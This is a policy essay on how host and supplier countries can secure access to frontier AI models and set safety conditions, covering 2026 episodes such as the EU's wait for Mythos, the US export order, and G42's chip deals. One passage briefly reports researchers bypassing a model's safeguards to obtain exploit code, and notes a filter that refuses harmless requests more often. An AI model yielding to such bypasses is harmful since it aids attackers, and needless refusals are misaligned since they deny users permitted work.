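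The weakest part of the proposal is the guarantee of continued access. An American developer's promise cannot bind the US government, and foreign sites may give the company less independence than the proposal assumes. The host could treat the site as collateral and threaten to seize it if access stopped, but the site would lose value quickly unless its owner kept replacing the chips. If a local company owns the site, seizing it would not punish the developer.

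Cost is another obstacle. One reader of the proposal replied that most middle powers are badly placed to build data centres on a huge scale, and asked whether they would stay together as a bloc or make separate deals. The UAE, one of the few countries with the money and power to build on that scale, made its deal alone. It gave up its Chinese ties, whereas Forethought proposes that middle powers keep China available as an alternative.

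The proposal might also work against safety. Its author concedes that alerting middle powers to the stakes could speed up AI development, and that having more strong competitors could lead to more dangerous races. A host that depends on a developer for guaranteed access may hesitate to publish a bad test result or to delay a release. Including testing rights and incident reports in the original agreement would reduce this problem, because the host would not have to ask for them later as a favour.

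### Hosting a plant and learning from it

Governments often hope that local firms will learn from a foreign plant how to do the work themselves. Hungary bet heavily on this with batteries for electric cars. In 2022 the Chinese manufacturer CATL announced a €7.3 billion factory in Debrecen, which the state supported with about €800 million in grants, tax allowances and infrastructure. *Hosting is not capturing* (Bartha, 2026) compared battery firms with other large Hungarian companies using accounts from 2010 to 2024.

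Hungary's battery industry grew enormously, but its firms stayed in the least valuable stage of production, making cells, and did not cover their own costs. They captured about as much value as other young foreign-owned plants in the country. Bartha argues that battery-making replaced car assembly without improving Hungary's position. The subsidy terms help explain this. Companies had to meet targets for investment, revenue and jobs, while officials only had to consider whether a project would build skills. The scheme also offered support that depended on building capability, but nobody used it.

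These results may understate what host countries learn, because the plants are young and company accounts miss some kinds of learning, such as that of engineers who later start their own firms. Still, they are in line with the modest gains that Chinese carmakers made from joint ventures, and a country probably learns less from a data centre than from a factory. Data centre staff keep the machines cool and running, and hardly any work on the models. The Narvik project may need 1,500 workers at the peak of construction, but most of those jobs will end when the buildings are finished.

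Norway has obtained some local involvement beyond construction. The University of Tromsø (UiT) signed its largest agreement with a private company, to work with Aker Nscale, the venture then behind the site (Eidum, 2025, *UiT and Aker Nscale to collaborate on major AI initiative*). The regional energy company Nordkraft will help to manage the buildings through a joint venture with Nscale (Telecompaper, *Nscale sets up Narvik data centre management JV*). This could make Norwegians better at running data centres, which is useful, but to learn to train or test AI models, Norwegian researchers would need regular time on the chips. A government could write this into the permit as a number of chip-hours a year at a stated price, which an auditor could check against the operator's records.

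## What happens when a developer or its own government withholds a model?

A data centre on home soil gives a country little protection if a foreign developer or government withholds the model that runs in it. American allies faced this problem three times in 2026. Anthropic kept a powerful model from the EU in the spring, the US government barred foreigners from two Anthropic models in June, and by September the White House was asking developers to keep new models from British testers until American officials had tested them. The allies regained at least part of their access each time. But by then the decision to withhold models had largely passed from the companies to the US government, which is much harder for a host government to threaten.

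### The EU's five-month wait for Mythos

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find serious flaws in software and write code to exploit them. It gave the model to about 50 organisations, most of them American, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company would not sell the model openly because, as far as it knew, no developer had safeguards strong and precise enough to prevent misuse. It also expected many other companies to have equally capable models within six to twelve months, so defenders needed a head start. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws.

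Britain's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos early, but no EU body could. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that the European Commission had held four or five meetings with the company by 11 May without getting access. European banks were especially worried, because many rely on old software and the largest American banks already had the model.

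The White House opposed wider access on security grounds. Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, suggested to Schaefer that Anthropic may also have wanted only the best outside testers, with little bureaucracy or risk of leaks. The British institute had a record of such work, while the EU's AI Office was "an unknown quantity".

OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for the same kind of work. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who runs the OpenAI for Countries programme, wrote to the Commission with the offer in May, and the company added security briefings for European businesses and governments. The offer earned OpenAI goodwill with a regulator that would soon be able to fine it. The EU could also test OpenAI's model, but those tests could not show what an attacker could do with Mythos.

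The Commission also tried a threat. *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it received access if it needed it. The legal basis was uncertain because Anthropic could argue that it had not yet supplied Mythos in the EU. But Anthropic sold other models in Europe and would have to deal with the same officials about them for years.

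Some Europeans thought the matter less urgent. Hans de Vries, formerly on the management board of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, told members of the European Parliament that companies were already successfully using less sophisticated models to find and repair their own flaws.

Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that Commission officials planned to visit Anthropic in San Francisco on 28 May. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic had told the Commission over the weekend that ENISA could join Project Glasswing. The next day the company announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The EU may have won its place through persistence or the August threat, or Anthropic may have included ENISA in an expansion it was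 already planning.

ENISA could not start work until the two sides agreed on terms, including how much of the EU's own systems Anthropic could reach through Mythos, according to Diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos*. Then the American order of 12 June stopped all foreign access. On 1 July the Commission said that Anthropic's invitation had still not led to access (MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026)).

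ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, more than three months after the offer and five months after Anthropic announced the model. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that the agency did not get the newer version, Mythos 5.1. ENISA may use the model only for defence, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

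Access came about five weeks after the Commission's powers took effect and ten weeks after Washington lifted its controls, so either change could have helped. Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. A formal demand in August would have put the company between two governments, which the Commission probably wanted to avoid.

The EU might have done better with an offer of secure testing than with a threat. If Law is right about why Anthropic refused, the company wanted testers who would not leak the model. The Commission and ENISA are now working on a plan for structured access to advanced models, and Techzine reports that it includes a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. If the platform had existed in April, Anthropic would have had one less reason to refuse, though the White House would still have objected.

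### The American order of 12 June

The US government had just created a voluntary system for checking new models. An executive order of 2 June gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. Developers of models above a threshold could then let officials examine those models for up to 30 days before giving them to "trusted partners" (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). According to Roll Call (2026), the administration had considered compulsory reviews but dropped the idea.

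On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only Glasswing partners could use it. American officials had helped test Fable, and a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the officials had approved its release (Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)).

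Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before letting any foreign national, in any country, use either version. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the order arrived by letter at 5:21pm on a Friday. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody, including Americans.

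The table shows who could use each version. It draws on Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and, for the exemptions of 26 June, on Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General public | Project Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | US organisations on a government list, with their foreign staff, and Anthropic's own foreign staff |
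| 1 July | General public, worldwide | Still only the approved US organisations |

The government acted after Amazon's researchers reported a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. They had gotten the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. According to Axios, the administration believed Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns.

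Anthropic called the flaws minor. It later reported that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the order denied allies an ability that China already had. The company had an interest in this finding, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position.

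Politics may have played a part too. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. That dispute can't explain everything, because in the same month the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI complied, though Sam Altman complained that the process was not "optimal".

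The law behind the order was untested. Lutnick's letter cited two grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an existing regulation lets it require a licence when a product might reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

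The law firm raises three difficulties. First, the department had previously proposed to control models' weights, but never a model itself. Second, it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power. Third, the regulation on military intelligence names particular countries, whereas the order applied to the citizens of every country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

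Most foreign users of American models access them remotely, so the department's reading of the law would allow it to cut off a whole country by sending a letter. The department has not given up that reading. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that when Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, he reserved the right to bring them back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

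Anthropic had promised to look for security risks and deal with them, to cooperate with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity to it. The company says it will give American officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, help from its staff, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and a large allocation of computing power for testing and research. Anthropic also trained a filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter also refuses harmless requests more often.

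Host governments have been asking developers for much the same things that Anthropic promised. The United States obtained these promises in eighteen days, and no host government has obtained as much by negotiation. The order did not produce all of them, because some continued nearly two years of joint testing. The new filter protects Fable's users in every country, but the early access and the warnings go to American officials.

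### What allied governments could do about the order

Allied leaders objected within days. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said on 14 June that nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify" afterwards (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). The European Commission said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners (The Decoder, *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*). At the G7 summit in Evian, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, welcomed the US government's recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but criticised a "strictly nationalist" reaction (Newsday, 2026).

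Macron had also discussed options with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). But Amodei couldn't lift the ban, so several delegations went to Lutnick on the evening of 15 June and raised the idea of letting selected "trusted partners" use the models. Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) quotes a diplomat saying the partners could be countries or companies.

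Lutnick said he worried that hostile intelligence services would get hold of the models, so the most useful thing an ally could offer him was help in preventing this, for example by vetting users jointly or guarding the places where the models run. Macron warned that American AI firms might lose value if they could be switched off like a light. Investors may take that seriously, but the loss would come slowly and would fall on the companies rather than the officials who give the orders.

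No public evidence shows that the allies' efforts changed the outcome. The exemptions of 26 June went to American organisations. Lutnick said he withdrew the controls because of his department's new evaluation of the diversion risk, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5, the public version, did return to every country at once, as the allies wanted, but foreign members of Project Glasswing had to keep waiting for Mythos 5.

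Preparation by customers would probably have helped more than diplomacy. The order covered only two models, and Anthropic's older ones stayed available. A hospital whose software could switch back to Claude Opus 4.8 would have had a somewhat weaker assistant for less than three weeks, while one whose records system was built around Fable 5 alone would have had no assistant. A government can require its public bodies to keep a second model ready, and it doesn't need anyone else's consent.

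### The review process since July

After June the White House kept control over who gets new models first. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of a July CNBC story, cites two people who said the administration was choosing which companies and agencies could use the latest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. A White House official denied that it approves private companies' releases. Both accounts can be true if officials make requests that companies treat as binding.

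On 4 August several technology companies went to Washington to review the draft rules for testing models under the June executive order. According to Forlini (2026), the White House planned to share the details only with companies that might take part. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that officials had finished the framework in August but had not published it. Other governments therefore cannot read the rules that may determine when their citizens get a model. If a model arrives late, they may not know whether to complain to the company or to Washington.

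The administration has since demanded more from developers on safety. In October its AI task force said that developers must report security incidents. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed an accord with the administration, and they accepted deadlines on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of the year they will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of their models, and by the end of January 2027 an independent committee of each company's board should meet to review compliance.

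Host governments may be able to use an audit like this. Once a developer has paid for it, sharing the findings with a friendly government adds little burden beyond the risk of leaks. A host could ask for the auditor's report as a condition of a public contract, without requiring any new work from the developer.

### The White House and Britain's testers

In September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 only for a set of American organisations. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had tested the original Mythos, did not get it. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and President Trump met the new British prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations.

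Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, writes that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. A senior American official told Politico that the companies were American and the government wanted to be sure American systems were secure before partners saw the models. He said it had followed the same policy with every new frontier model. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, points out that the request was the institute's second setback in a month.

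The companies did not object, according to Politico reporting summarised in Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). They had little reason to object. The White House had made only a request, but the Commerce Department had sent Anthropic a letter in June threatening criminal and civil penalties, and it could send another. Britain's agreements with the companies had no legal force.

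A government that asks only to test a model first can still keep a second government from testing it before launch. Suppose the American review takes the full 30 days, and the quickest round of British tests then takes one to two weeks. A developer that wanted both before launch would have to hold back a finished model for five or six weeks. It would be more likely to launch after the American review, so the British would be testing a model already on sale. If the two governments tested at the same time, the problem would mostly disappear.

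Britain had few threats it could make. It could have held back its own findings or cooperated less on intelligence, though it needs that cooperation as much as the Americans do. But it could offer useful work. The institute had tested China's Kimi K3 jointly with American officials only two months earlier, and its findings about American models help protect American users.

Britain seems to have relied on persuasion. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, and that developers could again give the institute early access without trouble from Washington. According to Kommersant's summary, the reversal followed lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, and the institute will see models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the report (The Straits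 Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026)).

The reversal fits the pattern of concessions in which a government gives up little. American officials can still test every model themselves, and Washington kept a capable partner. Britain gained no new right. The companies may share their models but don't have to, and the White House could repeat its request before the next release.

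### Trade threats against foreign rules

A home government can also protect its companies from a host country's demands by threatening the host's trade. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and regulations that the administration considered unfair to American companies. Canada was the clearest test of this tactic.

Canada's digital services tax, which became law in June 2024, charged large technology companies 3% of their revenue from Canadian users, going back to 2022. The first payments were due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June Trump broke off trade talks because of the tax and promised to announce new tariffs within a week. Late on 29 June Canada said it would repeal the tax, and the talks resumed.

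Canada dropped the tax quickly because even a small chance of a serious tariff outweighed the revenue. Its parliamentary budget officer had expected the tax to raise C$7.2 billion over five years, or about C$1.4 billion a year. Canada's goods exports to the United States were worth several hundred times as much each year, and more than 70% of everything it exported went there.

Canada's concession led to talks but no settlement. On 1 August the United States raised its tariff on Canadian goods outside the North American trade agreement from 25% to 35%, and in October Trump broke off talks again, this time over a television advertisement. By then Canada had given up something it could have traded for a firm commitment. Britain did better by keeping its own 2% digital services tax in the trade deal it reached with Washington in May 2025.

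The US has threatened the EU over rules as well as taxes. In late August 2025, according to Journal du Net's *L'Europe s'inquiète après la désactivation de Mythos 5 et Fable 5*, Trump spoke of restricting exports of protected American technology and chips to countries that penalised American companies. That December the US Trade Representative's office named European firms that it might penalise in return, including SAP, Spotify and the AI developer Mistral. The EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, a delay that European companies had also requested. But it kept its rules for general-purpose models, and the AI Office's powers took effect on schedule in August 2026.

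Washington is probably less likely to retaliate against a safety rule than against a tax. The Canadian tax took money mainly from American companies, whereas a duty to test models can apply equally to a host's own developers. Testing also costs a frontier developer only a small part of its revenue. Washington would find it awkward to call outside audits and incident reports discriminatory after asking its own companies for them. A large fine would look much more like the Canadian tax. A host that wants safety practices and fears tariffs therefore has reason to ask for access and reports first, and to hold its local firms to the same rules.

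### China's draft export controls

Chinese developers may soon need their own government's permission to meet some foreign requests. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and one aim was to prevent misuse. Until it issues a final list, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

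The draft differs from the American order of June in what it leaves alone.

| How a foreign customer gets the model | American order, June 2026 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| App, website or programming interface | Licence required | Not covered |
| Restricted model running on servers abroad | Licence required | Covered |
| Model already published for download | Did not arise, since Anthropic keeps its weights secret | Exempt |
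| New open-source release | Did not arise | Simplified licensing |

The draft would therefore leave a host free to use a Chinese model by sending data to the developer's servers, which gives the host the least control. A ministry that wanted to run a restricted model in its own data centre might need Beijing's approval. So might a foreign AI safety institute that asked for the weights of an unreleased model, though it could presumably still test the model through a programming interface.

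A country that plans to fall back on Chinese downloadable models can keep the ones it already has, and the exemption for published technology is clear. Its access to new models depends on how the ministry applies its simplified licensing, which Beijing could tighten in retaliation for American controls. The ministry's aim of preventing misuse might also help a host country if the ministry made safeguards a condition of a licence.

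### Whether customers will build alternatives

The history of encryption supports the argument that cut-offs become less effective because they drive customers to build alternatives. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and generally limited exported software to 40-bit keys, short enough that a French researcher broke one in about eight days in 1995 using his colleagues' idle computers. Foreign companies sold the stronger products that American firms could not export. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, and in January 2000 the US government largely gave up the controls.

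Galileo, Europe's alternative to GPS, took longer. European governments approved it in 2002, and it began its first services in December 2016, at a cost of more than €10 billion. Europeans still use GPS, and most phones use both systems, but Europeans would no longer be left without a signal if the United States switched GPS off.

Building an alternative to a withheld AI model is more like building satellites than writing encryption software. A few good mathematicians could write an encryption program from published methods. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the cost of leading AI systems grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion now would cost between $8 billion and $43 billion in three years. A Galileo satellite is designed to work for about twelve years, but a leading AI model falls behind within months, so Europe would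 have to pay for its alternative repeatedly.

European researchers disagreed in June about whether Europe should try to build its own capable models. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run them, and Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", with joint investment in models and chips. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought that Europe could not compete with models like Mythos and should instead secure access through contracts tied to data centres, backed by credible trade threats.

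Each side has a problem. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen said that Mistral had "fallen far behind" and that Europe lacks the data centres and electricity to catch up. But no contract with Anthropic would have overridden the June order. Röttger's trade threats would target the right party but would also invite the kind of retaliation Canada faced.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a middle course in which smaller countries control where models run, who may use them and what happens to the data, but leave the training of frontier models to others. This would keep hospitals and ministries working during a cut-off, which is most of what a government needs from an alternative, although it would not replace Mythos.

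Customers have begun to look for alternatives, but so far they have mostly made announcements. Macron said that France would increase funding for its own AI industry. BNP Paribas, one of Europe's largest banks, expanded its work with Mistral to prepare for the new hacking models while Europeans still had no access to Mythos, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. Semafor's *US' Mythos restrictions heighten EU tech fears* describes governments working together to depend less on both the United States and China.

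Both American restrictions in 2026 were short. The export controls lasted eighteen days, and the White House dropped its request about British testing within about three weeks of the first reports. American companies were losing customers' trust and, in June, sales, so the US government had a reason to end the restrictions before other countries moved from planning alternatives to ordering chips.

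## Can countries that supply chips and chipmaking equipment set safety conditions?

The United States can withhold chips as well as models, and it has used chips to change a foreign AI developer's behavior. G42, the Emirati company building Stargate UAE, also trains its own models, including the Arabic-English model Jais. Huawei had supplied some of G42's servers, and American officials feared that G42 would pass American technology to China. To get Nvidia's chips, G42 agreed to give up Huawei's equipment and accepted American rules on who could use its computers.

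The Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and Japan also control inputs that frontier developers need. They would find it harder than the United States to set safety conditions, because they mostly sell to chipmakers rather than to developers, and because they depend on the United States themselves.

### How G42 changed sides

In November 2023 the New York Times reported on G42's ties to Chinese companies. Within weeks G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would phase out purchases of Huawei hardware (Fortune, 2023). He told the Financial Times that "we cannot work with both sides". In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. Tarun Chhabra, a White House adviser, welcomed the deal because it had pushed out Huawei (Fortune, 2024).

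American pressure over Huawei had failed in the UAE before. Fortune (2024) also reported that the Emirati government refused to remove all Huawei hardware from its telecoms networks and lost a deal to buy American F-35 fighter jets. Replacing one company's servers is much cheaper than rebuilding a country's networks. The UAE could also buy French jets instead, as it did in 2021, whereas G42 had no equally good substitute for Nvidia's chips.

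The American terms changed several times. The table draws on Microsoft (2025) for the 2024 agreement and Microsoft's licences, Axios' *Scoop* (2024) for the first licence, the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, and the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

| Date | What G42 or its partner received | Terms |
|---|---|---|
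| April 2024 | Microsoft's $1.5 billion | A binding agreement between the two companies to meet American standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI and checks on customers |
| September 2024 | Chips for a site in the UAE that Microsoft runs | No entry for staff of Chinese organisations or people under American sanctions; no training of models for people from countries under an American arms embargo |
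| September 2025 | The equivalent of 60,400 older Nvidia A100 chips, for Microsoft | "Updated and stringent" safeguards |
| November 2025 | Up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, for G42 itself | Security and reporting requirements |
| July 2026 | Chips without a licence, for G42 and its cloud business, Core42 | Approval ends on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or Washington renews it |

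Nearly all of these terms are about security. They govern who may enter a building or rent its chips, and they exist to keep technology from China. Microsoft lists "responsible AI", which could include safety, among the subjects of the 2024 agreement, but its summary does not mention testing models or reporting incidents. The July 2026 rule requires neither. Some of the security terms would still make AI safer. A company that checks its customers is less likely to rent chips to a criminal, and a guarded building protects model weights from thieves.

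### Whether G42 has kept to the terms

Outsiders can check very little of G42's compliance. The Commerce Department promised to monitor the November 2025 licence continuously, but the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (January 2026) still urged the department to publish the requirements.

In February 2026 G42 announced plans to build a system giving continuous, verifiable information on where its American chips are, who controls them and what they are doing. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress that the project was a voluntary pilot that could become a model for other large companies (Combs (2026), in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes the pilot as already giving American partners a real-time view. Neither G42's announcement nor the embassy's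 description includes any results.

There are two reasons for doubt. G42 sold its holdings in Chinese companies, but Axios, citing Bloomberg, reported that a fund overseen by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al-Nahyan took them over. He is the UAE's national security adviser and G42's chairman, and his investment firm is G42's parent company. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* also cites a press report that American intelligence had caught G42 supplying technology that China used to improve its missiles. The document is partisan, and it does not date the transfer, which may have happened before G42 accepted any terms. Helberg gave a more favourable account, saying the UAE had worked to address American concerns about particular Chinese transactions whenever Washington raised them.

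The July 2026 rule relaxed the controls for reasons that had little to do with how well G42 guards its chips. It cites the UAE's help to the United States in the war against Iran and its investment of over $1 trillion in the American economy. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren, who linked G42's treatment to the purchase of 49% of the Trump family's cryptocurrency company by the Emirati royal behind G42. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that there would no longer be room for the debate that had taken place inside the administration over each licence. Core42's chief executive says its security controls will stay (The National, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, 2026).

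The expiry date preserves some American leverage, and the demand that comes with it is much larger than the one in 2023, when G42 had to change suppliers. G42 may now have to become an American company, or at least apply again. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) found that export control experts had never seen such a clause and did not know whether G42 could satisfy it by moving its legal home or whether an American company would have to buy a majority stake. American ownership would damage G42's business of selling "sovereign" computing to governments that want to stay outside American law, because American police with a warrant can demand an American company's data anywhere in the world.

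G42 is in a weaker position to refuse because it gave up Huawei, but it still has some leverage. Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake own shares in it, and the UAE has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Washington may also have included the clause only to have something to trade at the next renewal.

### Four other suppliers

The American threat worked partly because it could target one company. Nvidia sells its chips to named customers under American law, so Washington could block sales to G42 without cutting off other customers. Suppliers further up the chain control inputs that are harder to replace but also harder to withhold from a single developer. On the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a measure of market concentration, Akimitsu scores the use of frontier models at about 1,150, high-bandwidth memory at 4,174, advanced packaging at 8,100 and the most advanced lithography,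 the printing of circuits onto silicon, at the maximum of 10,000.

He also argues that these inputs make up such a small share of a finished product's cost that a higher price barely matters, and the main danger is losing the input altogether. This means a surcharge imposed by a supplier country would put little pressure on a developer. Cutting off supply would put pressure on the developer, but it would hurt other firms first.

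| Supplier | Path from supplier to AI developer | Who a cut-off would hurt first | What the United States controls in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands: ASML's lithography machines | ASML, then TSMC and the memory makers, then Nvidia, then a cloud company | Chipmakers that are expanding, and ASML itself | The light sources for ASML's best machines, which it makes in San Diego |
| South Korea: high-bandwidth memory | SK hynix and Samsung, then Nvidia, then a cloud company | Nvidia and the two Korean firms | Chipmaking tools, design software, and permission to equip Korean factories in China |
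| Taiwan: manufacture and packaging | TSMC, then Nvidia, Google or Amazon | TSMC and its American customers | Tools, design software and much of Taiwan's supply of weapons |
| Japan: light-sensitive chemicals, silicon wafers and tools | Japanese firms, then TSMC, SK hynix and Samsung, then Nvidia | Taiwanese and Korean chipmakers | American parts and software in Japanese tools, and Japan's defence |

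A Dutch cut-off of chipmaking machines would take the longest to affect a developer. Chipmakers could keep running the machines they have, though they would eventually need ASML's spare parts and engineers. Chips would run short later, when new factories opened without enough machines, and the shortage would affect every developer as well as phone and laptop makers. The Dutch government therefore could not target only the company that had refused to admit its testers.

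South Korea's position is stronger because memory goes into every AI processor. If both Korean firms stopped selling, the American company Micron would be left with about 18% of the current market. Under the earlier formula for power over an input, an equally useful supply would then cost about 2.4 times as much if s is 3. The shortage would be worse in the first months because Micron could not quickly build new factories. But Nvidia is SK hynix's main customer, so Seoul would be ordering one of South Korea's most valuable companies to give up most of its sales of this memory, perhaps permanently.

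Taiwan has the most direct link to developers and the best chance of targeting one of them. TSMC makes some chips that individual companies design, such as Google's AI processors, and could in principle refuse to make a particular company's design. However, American customers provide most of TSMC's revenue, and Taiwan relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese attack, so its government is unlikely to risk a quarrel with Washington over a developer's safety test results.

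Japan has tried withholding chip materials, though not over AI. In July 2019, during a dispute about wartime forced labour, it tightened controls on exports of three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. The chipmakers kept producing throughout, while Korea found other suppliers and paid for local production. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. If Japan withheld materials to influence an American AI developer, it would again hurt South Korean chipmakers first.

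The foreign direct product rule applies American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology, and it reaches almost every advanced chip factory. In 2020 the United States used it to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei. The rule cannot force TSMC to make a sale, so a supplier country could still refuse one, but the United States could respond by withholding the tools and software that the country's own factories need. None of the other four countries has comparable control over its products once a foreign firm has built them into something else.

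Supplier countries cannot threaten to withhold products that export controls already keep from Chinese developers, though these developers would seem easier to pressure because the countries depend on them less. The Dutch government has kept ASML's best machines from China since 2019, after American pressure, and American rules restrict sales of advanced memory and processors there. A supplier country could offer to relax the controls in return for safety practices, but it would need American consent.

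### Nexperia and the cost of retaliation

Retaliation can be expensive even when the product is cheap, as a dispute over the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia shows. Nexperia makes simple chips for cars and household electronics and belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. In September 2025 the Dutch government intervened under a 1952 law on essential goods, saying it wanted to keep the company from moving operations to China. China then banned exports of Nexperia chips packaged in Dongguan, and carmakers ran short, according to Reuters' *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages*.

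The Dutch government suspended its order that November, about two months after issuing it, and China eased its ban. But a Dutch court had separately taken control of the company away from Wingtech, and the two halves of Nexperia have been fighting ever since. In July 2026 the Chinese and Dutch governments agreed that the companies should settle the matter themselves, according to Wang (2026), in *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss*. The companies went to court instead:

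- In September a court in Dongguan froze assets worth 2.1 billion yuan, or about $300 million, according to Yicai Global's *Wingtech Secures Freeze on Dutch Chipmaker Nexperia’s China Assets Amid Control Battle* (2026).
- In November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech says the order has no effect in China and that it will appeal (Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*).
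- Nexperia has since sued Wingtech for $2 billion, accusing it of building a separate supply chain in China.

The court-appointed officials overseeing Nexperia are now looking for investors. They deny planning to split up the company, though Wingtech says they proposed separating the Chinese operations from the rest (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026). Wingtech's shares lost more than 70% of their value between the start of 2026 and mid-November (Yicai Global, *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*, 2026).

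The Dutch intervention kept the European part of the company out of Wingtech's control, but the Chinese part now runs on its own, which is roughly what the government had feared. The dispute first hurt carmakers, which had no part in it. China controlled only the packaging step, but that gave it leverage because nobody could quickly replace it.

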